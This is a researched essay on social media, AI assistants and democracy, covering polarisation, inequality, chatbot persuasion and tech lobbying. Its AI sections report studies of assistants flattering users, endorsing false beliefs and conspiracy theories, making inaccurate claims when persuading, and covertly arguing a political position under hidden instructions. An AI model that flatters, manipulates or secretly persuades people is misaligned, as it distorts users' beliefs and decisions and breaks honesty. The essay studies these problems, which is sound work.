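These losses could reflect better accountability. Confidence fell only in countries that didn't censor the internet, and it fell further where the government controlled newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval of government. Real corruption scandals increased the perception of corruption more in regions with 3G than in those without it. So did revelations from the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies. This suggests that many people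 were learning something true about their governments, which citizens need to do to judge and remove officials.

The finding on censorship may not hold everywhere. *The impact of internet use in the digital era on public political* reports that internet users in China, where censorship is heavy, trust the government less than non-users do. But the study compares people who chose to go online with people who didn't, and the two groups may already have differed in how much they trusted the government.

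The European election results are harder to interpret as good news. Guriev and colleagues examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies. As 3G coverage in the average region rose from 37% to 90% of the population, governing parties lost 4.7 percentage points of the vote. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6. Other opposition parties, including the Greens, did not gain. Turnout fell by 2 points, contrary to the review's general finding that digital media increases participation.

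If voters had simply learned that their governments were corrupt, moderate opposition parties should have gained votes too, so Guriev and colleagues conclude that better information can't fully explain the populists' success. False stories, like those Jair Bolsonaro's presidential campaign spread through WhatsApp in Brazil in 2018, may have helped, but the researchers had no data to test this more widely. Scandals may also have made populists' claims about a corrupt establishment more believable. Because 3G brought news sites, messaging apps and social media at once, the researchers couldn't determine which of them mattered, let alone whether ranked feeds did. They did find that populists also lost votes when they were in government.

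Voters also have to remember what they learn, and Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev (2021), in *Technology and democracy*, worry that voters now forget faster. In September 2019, the British Supreme Court ruled that Prime Minister Boris Johnson had suspended Parliament unlawfully. Google searches on the subject fell by 93% within five days, and Johnson won an election by a landslide a few months later. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev also cite a finding that the most popular Twitter hashtags stayed popular for 17.5 hours in 2013 but only 11.9 hours in 2016. Both are weak evidence of political forgetting, because nobody has a comparable measure for the age of newspapers, and many of Johnson's voters may have remembered the suspension and approved of it.

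### Polarisation among people who are rarely online

Polarisation in the United States rose faster among older people, who use social media less, than among younger people. One would expect the reverse if social media were the main cause. *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) uses an index of nine measures, including feelings towards the other party and voting for the same party in presidential and congressional elections. Between 1996 and 2012 the index rose by 0.38 among people aged 75 and over, and by 0.05 among adults under 40. In 2012, fewer than 20% of the older group used social media, compared with 80% of the younger one. Donald Trump's election in 2016 is also hard to attribute simply to the internet. *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome* finds that he did better, relative to earlier Republican candidates,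 among the people least active online.

Older people could still have felt the effects indirectly, through younger relatives, television or more extreme politicians. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Boxell and colleagues reply that the internet could be the main cause only if these indirect effects were quite large compared with the direct one. Indirect effects could be that large, because a single politician can reach the whole electorate, but this is a much more specific claim than the usual complaint that feeds make their users hate each other. The data on age groups also end in 2012, before TikTok existed.

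The same three economists compared twelve wealthy countries in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*. Over about four decades, affective polarisation rose in six and fell in the other six, although internet use spread in all twelve. It didn't rise faster where online news use grew faster. The table shows the trends in seven of the countries, in points per decade on a scale from 0 to 100.

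| Country | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | +6.6 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

The last two columns support the critics of social media more than the first does. In all of the twelve countries except Switzerland, polarisation rose faster or fell more slowly after 2000 than before. But the estimates for Japan and Sweden after 2000 are based on three surveys each, and the change in trend is statistically significant only in Sweden and the United States. In Britain and Norway, polarisation has hardly changed since 2000, so widespread internet use doesn't inevitably increase it.

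Boxell and colleagues found that, of the factors they examined, polarisation among politicians had the strongest statistical link with polarisation among voters. They studied only twelve countries, so they are cautious about causes. Politicians may have divided their voters or followed them, and social media may have made both groups more polarised.

Exposure to false news is also very uneven. Grinberg and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that 1% of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 80% of exposure to false-news sources during the 2016 US election. False news is therefore unlikely to explain much of a change in a whole country's mood, at least directly.

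A small minority can still do serious political damage. In *Social Media vs. Democracy*, Müller, Schwarz and Shen studied the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They relied on differences in Twitter use that were plausibly unrelated to local politics, and found that greater exposure to social media predicted participation in the attack and donations to anti-democratic causes. They interpret this as a case of political elites using social media against democratic institutions.

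### Inequality, economic crises and ambitious leaders

Rau and Stokes (2024) find in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* that economic inequality is one of the strongest predictors of where democracy erodes. Between 1995 and 2020, 22 of the democracies they studied went through 23 periods of erosion. They measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and rises towards 100 as incomes become more unequal.

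In the simplest model, each extra Gini point multiplies the odds that a country's democracy is eroding in a given year by about 1.07. The United States has a Gini score of 38.4, 12 points above Sweden's 26.4, so its odds are about 1.07¹² ≈ 2.2 times as high. The predicted risk is 4% for Sweden, 8.4% for the United States, and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. Most democracies as unequal as the United States would not be eroding in any given year, so inequality leaves a lot unexplained.

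Ansell and Samuels (2018) earlier found no clear evidence across countries that inequality damages democracy. Brazil's democracy did not improve when inequality fell in the 2000s, and Turkey's deteriorated with no apparent change in inequality. Rau and Stokes use a more precise measure of erosion, and their result holds in more than 100 statistical models, but their study is observational.

In Rau and Stokes's fuller model, a country's odds of erosion rise by about 20% a year even if its inequality and income per person stay the same. They suggest that leaders learn from one another. Trump disputed his defeat in 2020 and his supporters attacked the Capitol, and very similar events followed Bolsonaro's defeat in Brazil. But social media also spread during these years, and we can't use a yearly trend to separate its effect from that of leaders copying each other.

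Economic shocks are another possible cause of democratic decline. *Walking the Talk*, a study of parties that reject democratic norms, cites earlier research linking democratic breakdown to economic crises and low levels of development.

Carothers and Hartnett (2024), in *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding*, mostly blame elected leaders with predatory ambitions and democracies' failure to constrain them. V-Dem's data fit this view fairly well. Of the 44 governments that were making their countries less democratic in 2025, 32 censored the media and 30 repressed civil society. These are deliberate acts by people in power, unlike the slow, leaderless loss of influence that writers on gradual disempowerment describe.

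Leaders who violate liberal democratic norms usually need some voters to tolerate it. *It's Not Just Trump* finds that Americans in both parties are more willing to accept such violations when their own party holds the presidency. One possible reason is frustration with a divided government that can't get anything done. The difference between the parties was already fairly wide in 2006, before most Americans had joined a social network.

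### Leaders who use social media

Social media may help an ambitious leader do more damage to democracy. Beacham and colleagues studied 97 democracies from 1992 to 2021 and found that backsliding became more likely as internet access spread, especially under "anti-pluralist" governing parties, which deny their opponents' legitimacy, tolerate political violence or want to restrict minorities' rights. Polarisation accounted for part of the association. They argue that simple messages that provoke anger or fear spread easily online, which suits such parties better than their rivals. Voters who come to see the opposition as dangerous may then forgive their own side for weakening the courts or the press.

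The study is observational, and Beacham and colleagues don't claim that technology gives these parties their aims. Anti-pluralism among governing parties has been rising since the mid-1990s, well before social media. In Hungary, social media extended a system of control that Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had already built with older media. Fidesz affiliates came to own around 500 newspapers and broadcasters. Many young Hungarians ignored those outlets, so organisations close to the party started using social media influencers to reach them.

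Political conditions may also shape hostility online. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026), in *Social media users experience more political hostility*, surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries and found that people in less equal and less democratic countries reported more hostility online. If unequal societies produce angrier citizens, some of the association between social media and democratic decline comes from inequality, and improving social media feeds would remove only part of the anger.

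When Brazil banned X in 2024, it came closer than most countries to testing how a platform affects a whole society. *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans* (2026) finds that politically engaged users responded very differently depending on their party. When one side sees a ban as an attack, the political fight over it can change people's views as much as losing the platform does, so the ban is a poor substitute for a neutral experiment.

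## Do AI assistants lead people to hand over their judgement?

A feed selects what a person sees and may distract her from thinking it through, but it leaves her to make up her own mind. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can do some of the judging for her. If she asks about a ballot measure, it can explain the measure, recommend a vote and draft a letter to her representative. This can replace her own thinking on the question, and the assistant's judgement may be better or worse than hers would have been.

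This also makes a loss harder to notice. A person who scrolls until one in the morning usually knows they lost the evening, but someone who takes bad advice from an assistant may feel that it helped.

### How approval can reward flattery

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then train it further to give answers that people like. In the common method that *Who's in Charge?* describes, people judge the model's answers, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their judgements. The developers then adjust the assistant to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. They now also use written principles and artificial examples, but human feedback is still central.

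Suppose a man asks an AI assistant whether he was right to shout at his sister. The assistant could tell him that anyone under such pressure would have done the same, or suggest that he apologise. If 55% of raters prefer the first answer, the preference model learns to score it slightly higher. Training the assistant strongly enough to maximise that score can make it give the comforting answer nearly every time, even though 45% of raters preferred the other one.

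In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the part of the training that limited flattery.

A person's rating of an answer is better evidence of what she wants than the time she spends using the assistant, because she has judged the answer. But she usually rates it before acting on the advice, so the company learns little from the rating about how the advice turned out.

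Researchers call an assistant's excessive agreement sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases.

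They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. About two-thirds imagined themselves in a dispute where the forum had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either backed or disagreed with them. The other 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were, on a scale from 1 to 7, after flattering replies than after critical ones.

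| | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.5 to +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.0 to −1.5 | −0.5 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Yet participants rated the flattering replies as better and trusted their source more. Those who thought a person had written the replies trusted them more than those who thought the same replies came from an AI, but flattery affected both groups' judgement about equally.

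The chatbot in the comparison group disapproved of what people had done, so the experiments can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. In the real conflicts, some participants may also have been in the right. Even so, the results show that people's approval of advice about their own behaviour is a poor guide to whether the advice is good.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

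*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, January 2026) looked for related problems in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

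Situational disempowerment can affect a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The paper illustrates all three with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The table adds patterns found in the conversations.

| Form | In the forest example | In the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant convinces her that a forest with endangered species is degraded scrubland | The assistant "confirms" that intelligence services are watching the user |
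| Distorted value judgements | It pressures her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about | It calls the user's partner "toxic" and says the user must leave |
| Distorted actions | It drafts her public comment, which doesn't reflect her position | It writes romantic messages word for word and says how long to wait before sending them |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and severe potential for the other two forms was rarer. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% about health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

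Users mostly asked for the assistant's judgement, with questions such as "am I wrong?", then accepted its verdict and came back for more. The assistant seldom invented facts outright. More often, it agreed with what the user already believed, or it claimed to know things that nobody could know, such as what another person was thinking. This is closer to the behaviour of Cheng and colleagues' flattering chatbots than to a machine imposing its own aims.

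### Potential and actual disempowerment

These rates measure the potential for disempowerment because the researchers couldn't see users' values or what users did after the conversation. The researchers compare this potential with a visit to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and much of her understanding of her illness. This control makes harm possible, but a good doctor doesn't use it to harm the patient.

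To find actual disempowerment, the researchers looked for users who said they had acted on a false belief or regretted following advice. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no clear cases of distorted value judgements. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories the assistant had endorsed, and most of these users still believed the theories.

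The true rates may be higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to return and tell the assistant. But the software can also mistake good advice for harm. It can't check whether a user's partner is abusive, and if the partner is, telling her to leave may be right. The paper reports that the software's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The paper also warns against treating the rates as precise.

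The problem appeared to grow over time. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had recently released two new models, but the rise took several months, so the releases can't fully explain it. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

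Better models could produce such a rise without doing more harm. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering, and another 400 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a new model stops making those mistakes, only 600 rated conversations remain, and the disempowering share rises from 3% to 5% even though the number is still 30.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. Ratings were also above average when users had come to believe something false, but well below average when they had acted on advice and regretted it. Perhaps people give an assistant lower ratings only for harm they have noticed.

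The researchers also tested whether Anthropic's training would reward disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts meant to invite them, had Claude answer each prompt 32 times, and let a standard preference model choose among the answers. The answers it chose were disempowering about as often as the full set. Training Claude with this preference model would therefore do little to increase or reduce such answers, at least on these artificial prompts.

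Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and Anthropic's own models rated the conversations. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the conversations are private, though the team published its instructions so that other companies could run it. Douglas and Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the team included people with opposing reasons to find little or much harm. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't replace independent access to the data.

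### Can chatbots change political opinions?

Chatbots can be very persuasive when instructed to be. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's views by about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A month after talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42% of the initial change.

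The models persuaded best when they supplied a lot of information. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which is evidence against the popular fear that chatbots will persuade people by exploiting their personal data. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Across all the models, 81% of claims were accurate. When a newer version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the false claims are probably a by-product of making so many claims.

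A person who changes her mind because of new facts is using her judgement, so she has hardly handed it over. But if more than a third of the claims she is given are wrong, she is judging from bad information, and she has little chance to check it in a nine-minute conversation.

Chatbots also changed people's preferences between candidates before recent elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports larger effects than political video advertisements usually have. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) adds that chatbots made less accurate claims when supporting right-wing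 positions.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who included four world champions and had picked the issues and prepared for hours. Speed seems to have made the difference, as the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since practised against it.

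Participants in all these experiments were paid to have a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters an assistant they had built. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used the assistant without this instruction, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study.

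Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved participants' opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the participants had been voting on a basic income, the hidden persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation by about 21 points.

Part of the reason is that the assistant seldom had a chance to mention basic income. It did so in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw it mentioned. Those who did changed their minds only slightly, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the assistant as more biased than the comparison group did and were a little less willing to keep using it.

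A determined company could try harder, for example by training the model to persuade instead of just instructing it, but users or outside auditors would then be more likely to notice. Velez and colleagues also point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election. Still, the study is good evidence that a company could not quietly persuade a whole country by changing a chatbot's instructions.

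The evidence is less reassuring about personal advice. Only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 asked for a voting recommendation, so an assistant rarely gets the chance to give one. But a man who asks whether he was right to shout at his sister is asking for the assistant's judgement, and he is ready to hear that he was right.

### When an assistant improves judgement

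The same persuasiveness can also correct mistakes. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A person who gives up a false belief after a chatbot answers her objections is better able to judge her government. In *Who's in Charge?*, the assistant's agreement strengthened similar beliefs, so the effect depends heavily on how the company has trained the assistant and what the user asks it to do.

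People also have to trust an assistant before it can correct them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT defended economists' consensus against common misconceptions. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. A company that used its assistant for propaganda could therefore make it less useful for correcting errors.

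Assistants may help people make decisions without pushing them towards a particular answer. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* presents prompts that help voters explore their choices in a primary. Older voter guides needed experts to prepare all the information beforehand, but an assistant can search for it, answer follow-up questions and explain it at the voter's level. The assistant can also invent facts or slant its answers, which the prompts are meant to prevent.

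Wider access to advice matters most for people who have nobody else to ask. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may get her deposit back because an assistant explained her rights. The evidence of benefit is weaker for emotional support. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit for psychological health or wellbeing.

People can delegate a task without losing agency. Few people who use satellite navigation regret that they can't steer by the stars. The woman in the forest example could ask an assistant to draft her public comment, read it, correct a sentence that overstates her view and send it. She would save an hour and still use her own judgement. She would lose some agency if she sent a comment she disagreed with, or if she had relied on drafts for so long that she could no longer tell whether she agreed.

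Patients also rely on doctors' judgement, but doctors have ethical training and professional duties, and patients can get a second opinion. A second AI assistant is easy to consult, but it may be a poor check on the first if developers trained both on the same kind of approval.

### Advertisements and companions

AI assistants could come to depend on attention for revenue, as feeds do. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and said they would not influence its answers. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would remain ad-free. An advertiser could gain more from an assistant than from a feed, because people tell an assistant what they are trying to decide. Even if advertisements don't influence the answers, a company that sells them earns more when people have more conversations. A company that charges a flat monthly fee gains less from long conversations, because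 they add to its computing costs, but it still needs customers to come back.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cared less about time spent than about whether people did what they came for. It also looks at whether they return, which, as with feeds, is better evidence of usefulness than time spent. But Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people 13% more likely to say they would return to the chatbot. A company that counts return visits could therefore mistake flattery for useful advice. It would learn more by asking people a month later whether they were glad they had followed the advice.

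The problem is worse for companion products, which sell friendship or romance with an AI character. Unlike a maths tutor, which has succeeded when the pupil no longer needs it, a companion business loses money when its customers find other company. Kulveit and colleagues expect such products to spread because an AI can offer unlimited affection, patience and understanding at any hour, which most people can't get from other people.

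People form these attachments to general assistants too. In the Claude conversations with moderate or severe attachment, users most often treated the assistant as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. Some gave it a name and an anniversary and kept files so that it would have a record of their history together. Lonely people may benefit from such a relationship, and some knowingly prefer it. But their dependence gives the company unusual power over them, because changing the model can alter or end a relationship they value.

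### Culture with less human correction

Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry from individuals to culture, by which they mean beliefs, habits and values as well as art. They treat ideas as competing to spread. Some spread because they help people, as a good recipe does, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, both kinds have needed people to pass them on, so a practice that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. This roughly limited the harm it could do.

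AI could weaken that limit by making, choosing and spreading content itself. Suppose a company generates a thousand versions of a companion character, keeps the ten that users find hardest to leave, then makes a thousand variations on those ten and repeats the test. The characters could improve faster than users learn to resist them, without any writer intending it. If people also rely on AI to recommend and review what they read and watch, fewer human editors, critics and friends can object.

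As an early example, the paper describes "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the personality survived partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

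This part of the case is an argument about incentives, with little data to support it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a culture full of AI companions and entertainment would not obviously be bad in itself, but they fear that people would be less able to steer it. So far, people have often corrected the problems they noticed. Developers now usually adjust their models to keep Sydney from reappearing, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. Subtler flattery is harder to catch, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' research often described chatbots that merely echoed them as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

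## What do technology companies gain from lobbying and campaign money?

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying the US government in 2025, more than any other company, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Meta earns nearly all its money from advertisements, so it fits the third step of the argument well, in which a company sells people's attention and spends some of the proceeds on influencing the government that could regulate it. AI companies fit less well because most of their money doesn't come from capturing attention. Nvidia sells chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic depend mostly on investors and paying customers. Their money could still weaken citizens' control of government just as much.

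Finding out what the money buys is much harder than counting it, because a bill that a company opposed might have failed anyway.

### How companies reach lawmakers

Registered lobbyists talk to officials on behalf of clients, and much of their work is supplying expertise. Suppose a congresswoman has one aide for technology, energy and transport, and a 200-page bill on AI audits arrives. A company's lobbyist can explain by the afternoon how such audits work, point out a clause that nobody could comply with, and offer better wording. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff described this in 2006 as a subsidy to lawmakers. In their account, lobbyists mostly help politicians who already agree with them get more done, and they change few minds.

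The advice may well be accurate, and Congress has needed more of it since it closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. But companies can afford to give far more advice than anyone else. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) reports that the European Commission held five workshops while drafting a package to loosen its digital rules. Of the 138 participants, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations. (LobbyControl campaigns for tighter limits on lobbying.)

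Companies also hire former officials for both their knowledge and their connections. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) separated the two by studying American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24%. They knew as much about policy as before, so their clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

Funding research is a slower way to gain influence. A company can choose a think tank whose staff already hold convenient views, so it doesn't need to dictate the conclusions. LobbyControl cites the Center for Data Innovation, which receives money from technology companies and urged the Trump administration to "fight back against EU laws". LobbyControl also says that Meta organised an open letter called "EU needs AI" in the name of European businesses, though at least a third of the signatories worked for Meta,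 received money from it or were close partners.

Campaign money takes two main forms. Donations to candidates usually have a legal limit, such as $5,900 per election for someone running for California's legislature. Independent spending on advertisements and leaflets has no limit, as long as the spender doesn't coordinate with the candidate.

Platforms can also reach millions of voters directly, which an oil company can't. In January 2012, the English Wikipedia shut down for a day and Google asked its users to sign a petition against SOPA, a bill to block foreign websites accused of piracy. ProPublica's count of members of Congress opposed to SOPA and its Senate counterpart rose from 31 to 101 almost overnight, and congressional leaders shelved both bills within days, even though Hollywood had lobbied hard for them. The people who phoned their representatives were doing what citizens should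 do in a representative government, and Wikipedia is a charity whose volunteers had agreed on the protest, but Google chose which bill its users would hear about.

Asking users to lobby can also fail. In March 2024, TikTok prompted its users to call Congress about a bill to force its sale, and a House committee approved the bill the same day by 50 votes to none. Platforms can also put pressure on governments by withdrawing a service. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 to avoid paying publishers under a new law, which showed other countries that they might lose news on those platforms if they passed a similar law.

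### Spending in Washington and Brussels

Companies report their US lobbying every quarter and declare a yearly budget in the EU's register. Meta was again the biggest technology spender in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. In the table, Amazon's quarterly figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Microsoft's from Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026). LobbyControl found the Brussels budgets in the EU register in May 2026.

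| | Washington, 2025 | Washington, a recent quarter | Brussels, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $5.9 million (July to September 2026) | over €10 million |
| Amazon | $17.9 million | $4.4 million (January to March 2026) | €9 million |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | about $3 million (April to June 2026) | €7 million |

Apple declares €8 million in lobbying spending in Brussels. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $13.1 million on lobbying in Washington in 2025. Sources differ on Alphabet's quarterly totals, possibly because it files through several subsidiaries. For April to June 2026, Issue One gives $5.3 million for Alphabet, while Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives $3.57 million for Google.

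Fortune (2026) reports that the biggest technology companies have nearly doubled their US lobbying since 2020. Six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, more than one for every two of the 535 voting members of Congress. Lobbying by AI companies is growing fastest, from a low base. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier.

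In Brussels, the 23 biggest technology lobbyists declare spending €73 million a year on lobbying, up 58% since 2020 and more than the biggest lobbyists in finance, energy or chemicals. The Brussels Times puts the whole digital sector's spending at €151 million. These numbers are rough because the companies report them themselves. LobbyControl found 16 large entries in the register that looked implausibly high, and suspected other companies of declaring too little. The registers also leave out much of the money spent on think tanks, advertising and elections.

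### Whose wishes does policy follow?

If money buys policy, rich people should get what they want more often than others. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used surveys on 1,779 proposed US policy changes from 1981 to 2002 to estimate support at different income levels, then checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. Changes supported by a fifth of affluent Americans passed about 18% of the time, while those supported by four-fifths passed about 45% of the time. Once Gilens and Page controlled for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, average citizens' support made almost no difference to whether a change passed.

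The result prompted headlines about American oligarchy, and political scientists have argued over it since. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, re-examined the same 1,779 proposals. Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy* reports that a majority of the rich and a majority of the middle class took opposite sides on only 185 of them. The rich got their way on 98 (53%) and the middle class on 87 (47%), a difference that could be due to chance.

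Gilens's reply to counts of this kind, as Washington Monthly (2016) notes, is that American government is biased towards leaving things as they are, so the size of a majority matters as well as its existence. A count that treats 51% and 80% support as the same ignores that size. It also records a win for people whenever they oppose a change that would have failed anyway.

A newer criticism concerns the method. Because the rich and the rest so often agree, Gilens's original analysis looked only at proposals where their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), Enns shows that this can make a group look powerless when it isn't. Four invented proposals illustrate the problem:

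| | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich people like it more | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Rich people like it more | 50% | 70% | 36% |
| Poor people like it more | 50% | 30% | 24% |
| Poor people like it more | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Among the proposals that the rich like more than the poor do, 20 percentage points more support from the poor goes with a 6-point higher chance of passing. The same is true among the proposals that the poor like more. But across all four proposals, the average chance of passing is 30% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favour. As support among the rich rises through the same levels, the average chance rises from 24% to 30% to 36%. This is called Simpson's paradox, and an analyst who missed it would wrongly conclude that the government ignores the poor.

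The analyst could still be right. A government that responded only to the rich would produce exactly these four numbers if a proposal's chance of passing were 15% plus 0.3 percentage points for each percentage point of support among the rich. Enns accepts that Gilens's data can't show how much weight each income group gets. But he finds that policy follows the opinion of the public as a whole, after accounting for the positions of business and other interest groups.

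In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated…"?* (2026), an exchange on his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion much. Proposals still pass more often when the affluent like them better than other people do. Enns replied that he doubts this is an advantage, because the pattern includes unpopular proposals that the affluent mostly oppose too. Both agree that the data leave out the people who matter most here. The "affluent" in these studies are at the 90th income percentile, where a family earned about $155,000 in 2022. Enns gives the example of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, who don't fund super PACs, the political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

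In *Reconsidering the Middle*, an earlier reply to Gilens, Enns agreed that middle-income people may often get the policies they want because richer people want them too. Both worry about this "democracy by coincidence" for the same reason that Powell refused to call a benevolent dictatorship representative. Such a democracy would fail on the questions where the interests of companies and citizens differ.

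Studies of this kind also average over nearly two thousand questions, from taxes to foreign policy. A technology company cares about a few dozen, many of them so technical that few voters have a view. Business may get its way on those much more often than the averages suggest.

### Why companies don't spend more

Meta's $26 million equals a little over an hour of its revenue. If governments sold policies worth billions for millions, we would expect companies to spend far more. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) examined this puzzle in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, reviewing some 40 earlier studies of whether donations change how members of Congress vote. In about three-quarters of the tests, donations had no significant effect or seemed to have the opposite of the intended effect. They concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics,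 much as they might give to a charity, and that politicians can raise enough from these donors to do without any particular company's money.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that donations buy votes. It is weaker evidence about the present, because super PACs only appeared in 2010. Recorded votes also don't capture earlier influence, and a company may have had a clause removed before the vote or kept a bill from reaching one.

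Political spending can also be worth the money when its effect is too small to detect. Suppose a rule would cost a company $1 billion, and $5 million of lobbying cuts its chance of passing from 30% to 29%. On average the company saves $10 million, twice what it spent. No study of voting records could detect a one-point change in a single bill's chance of passing.

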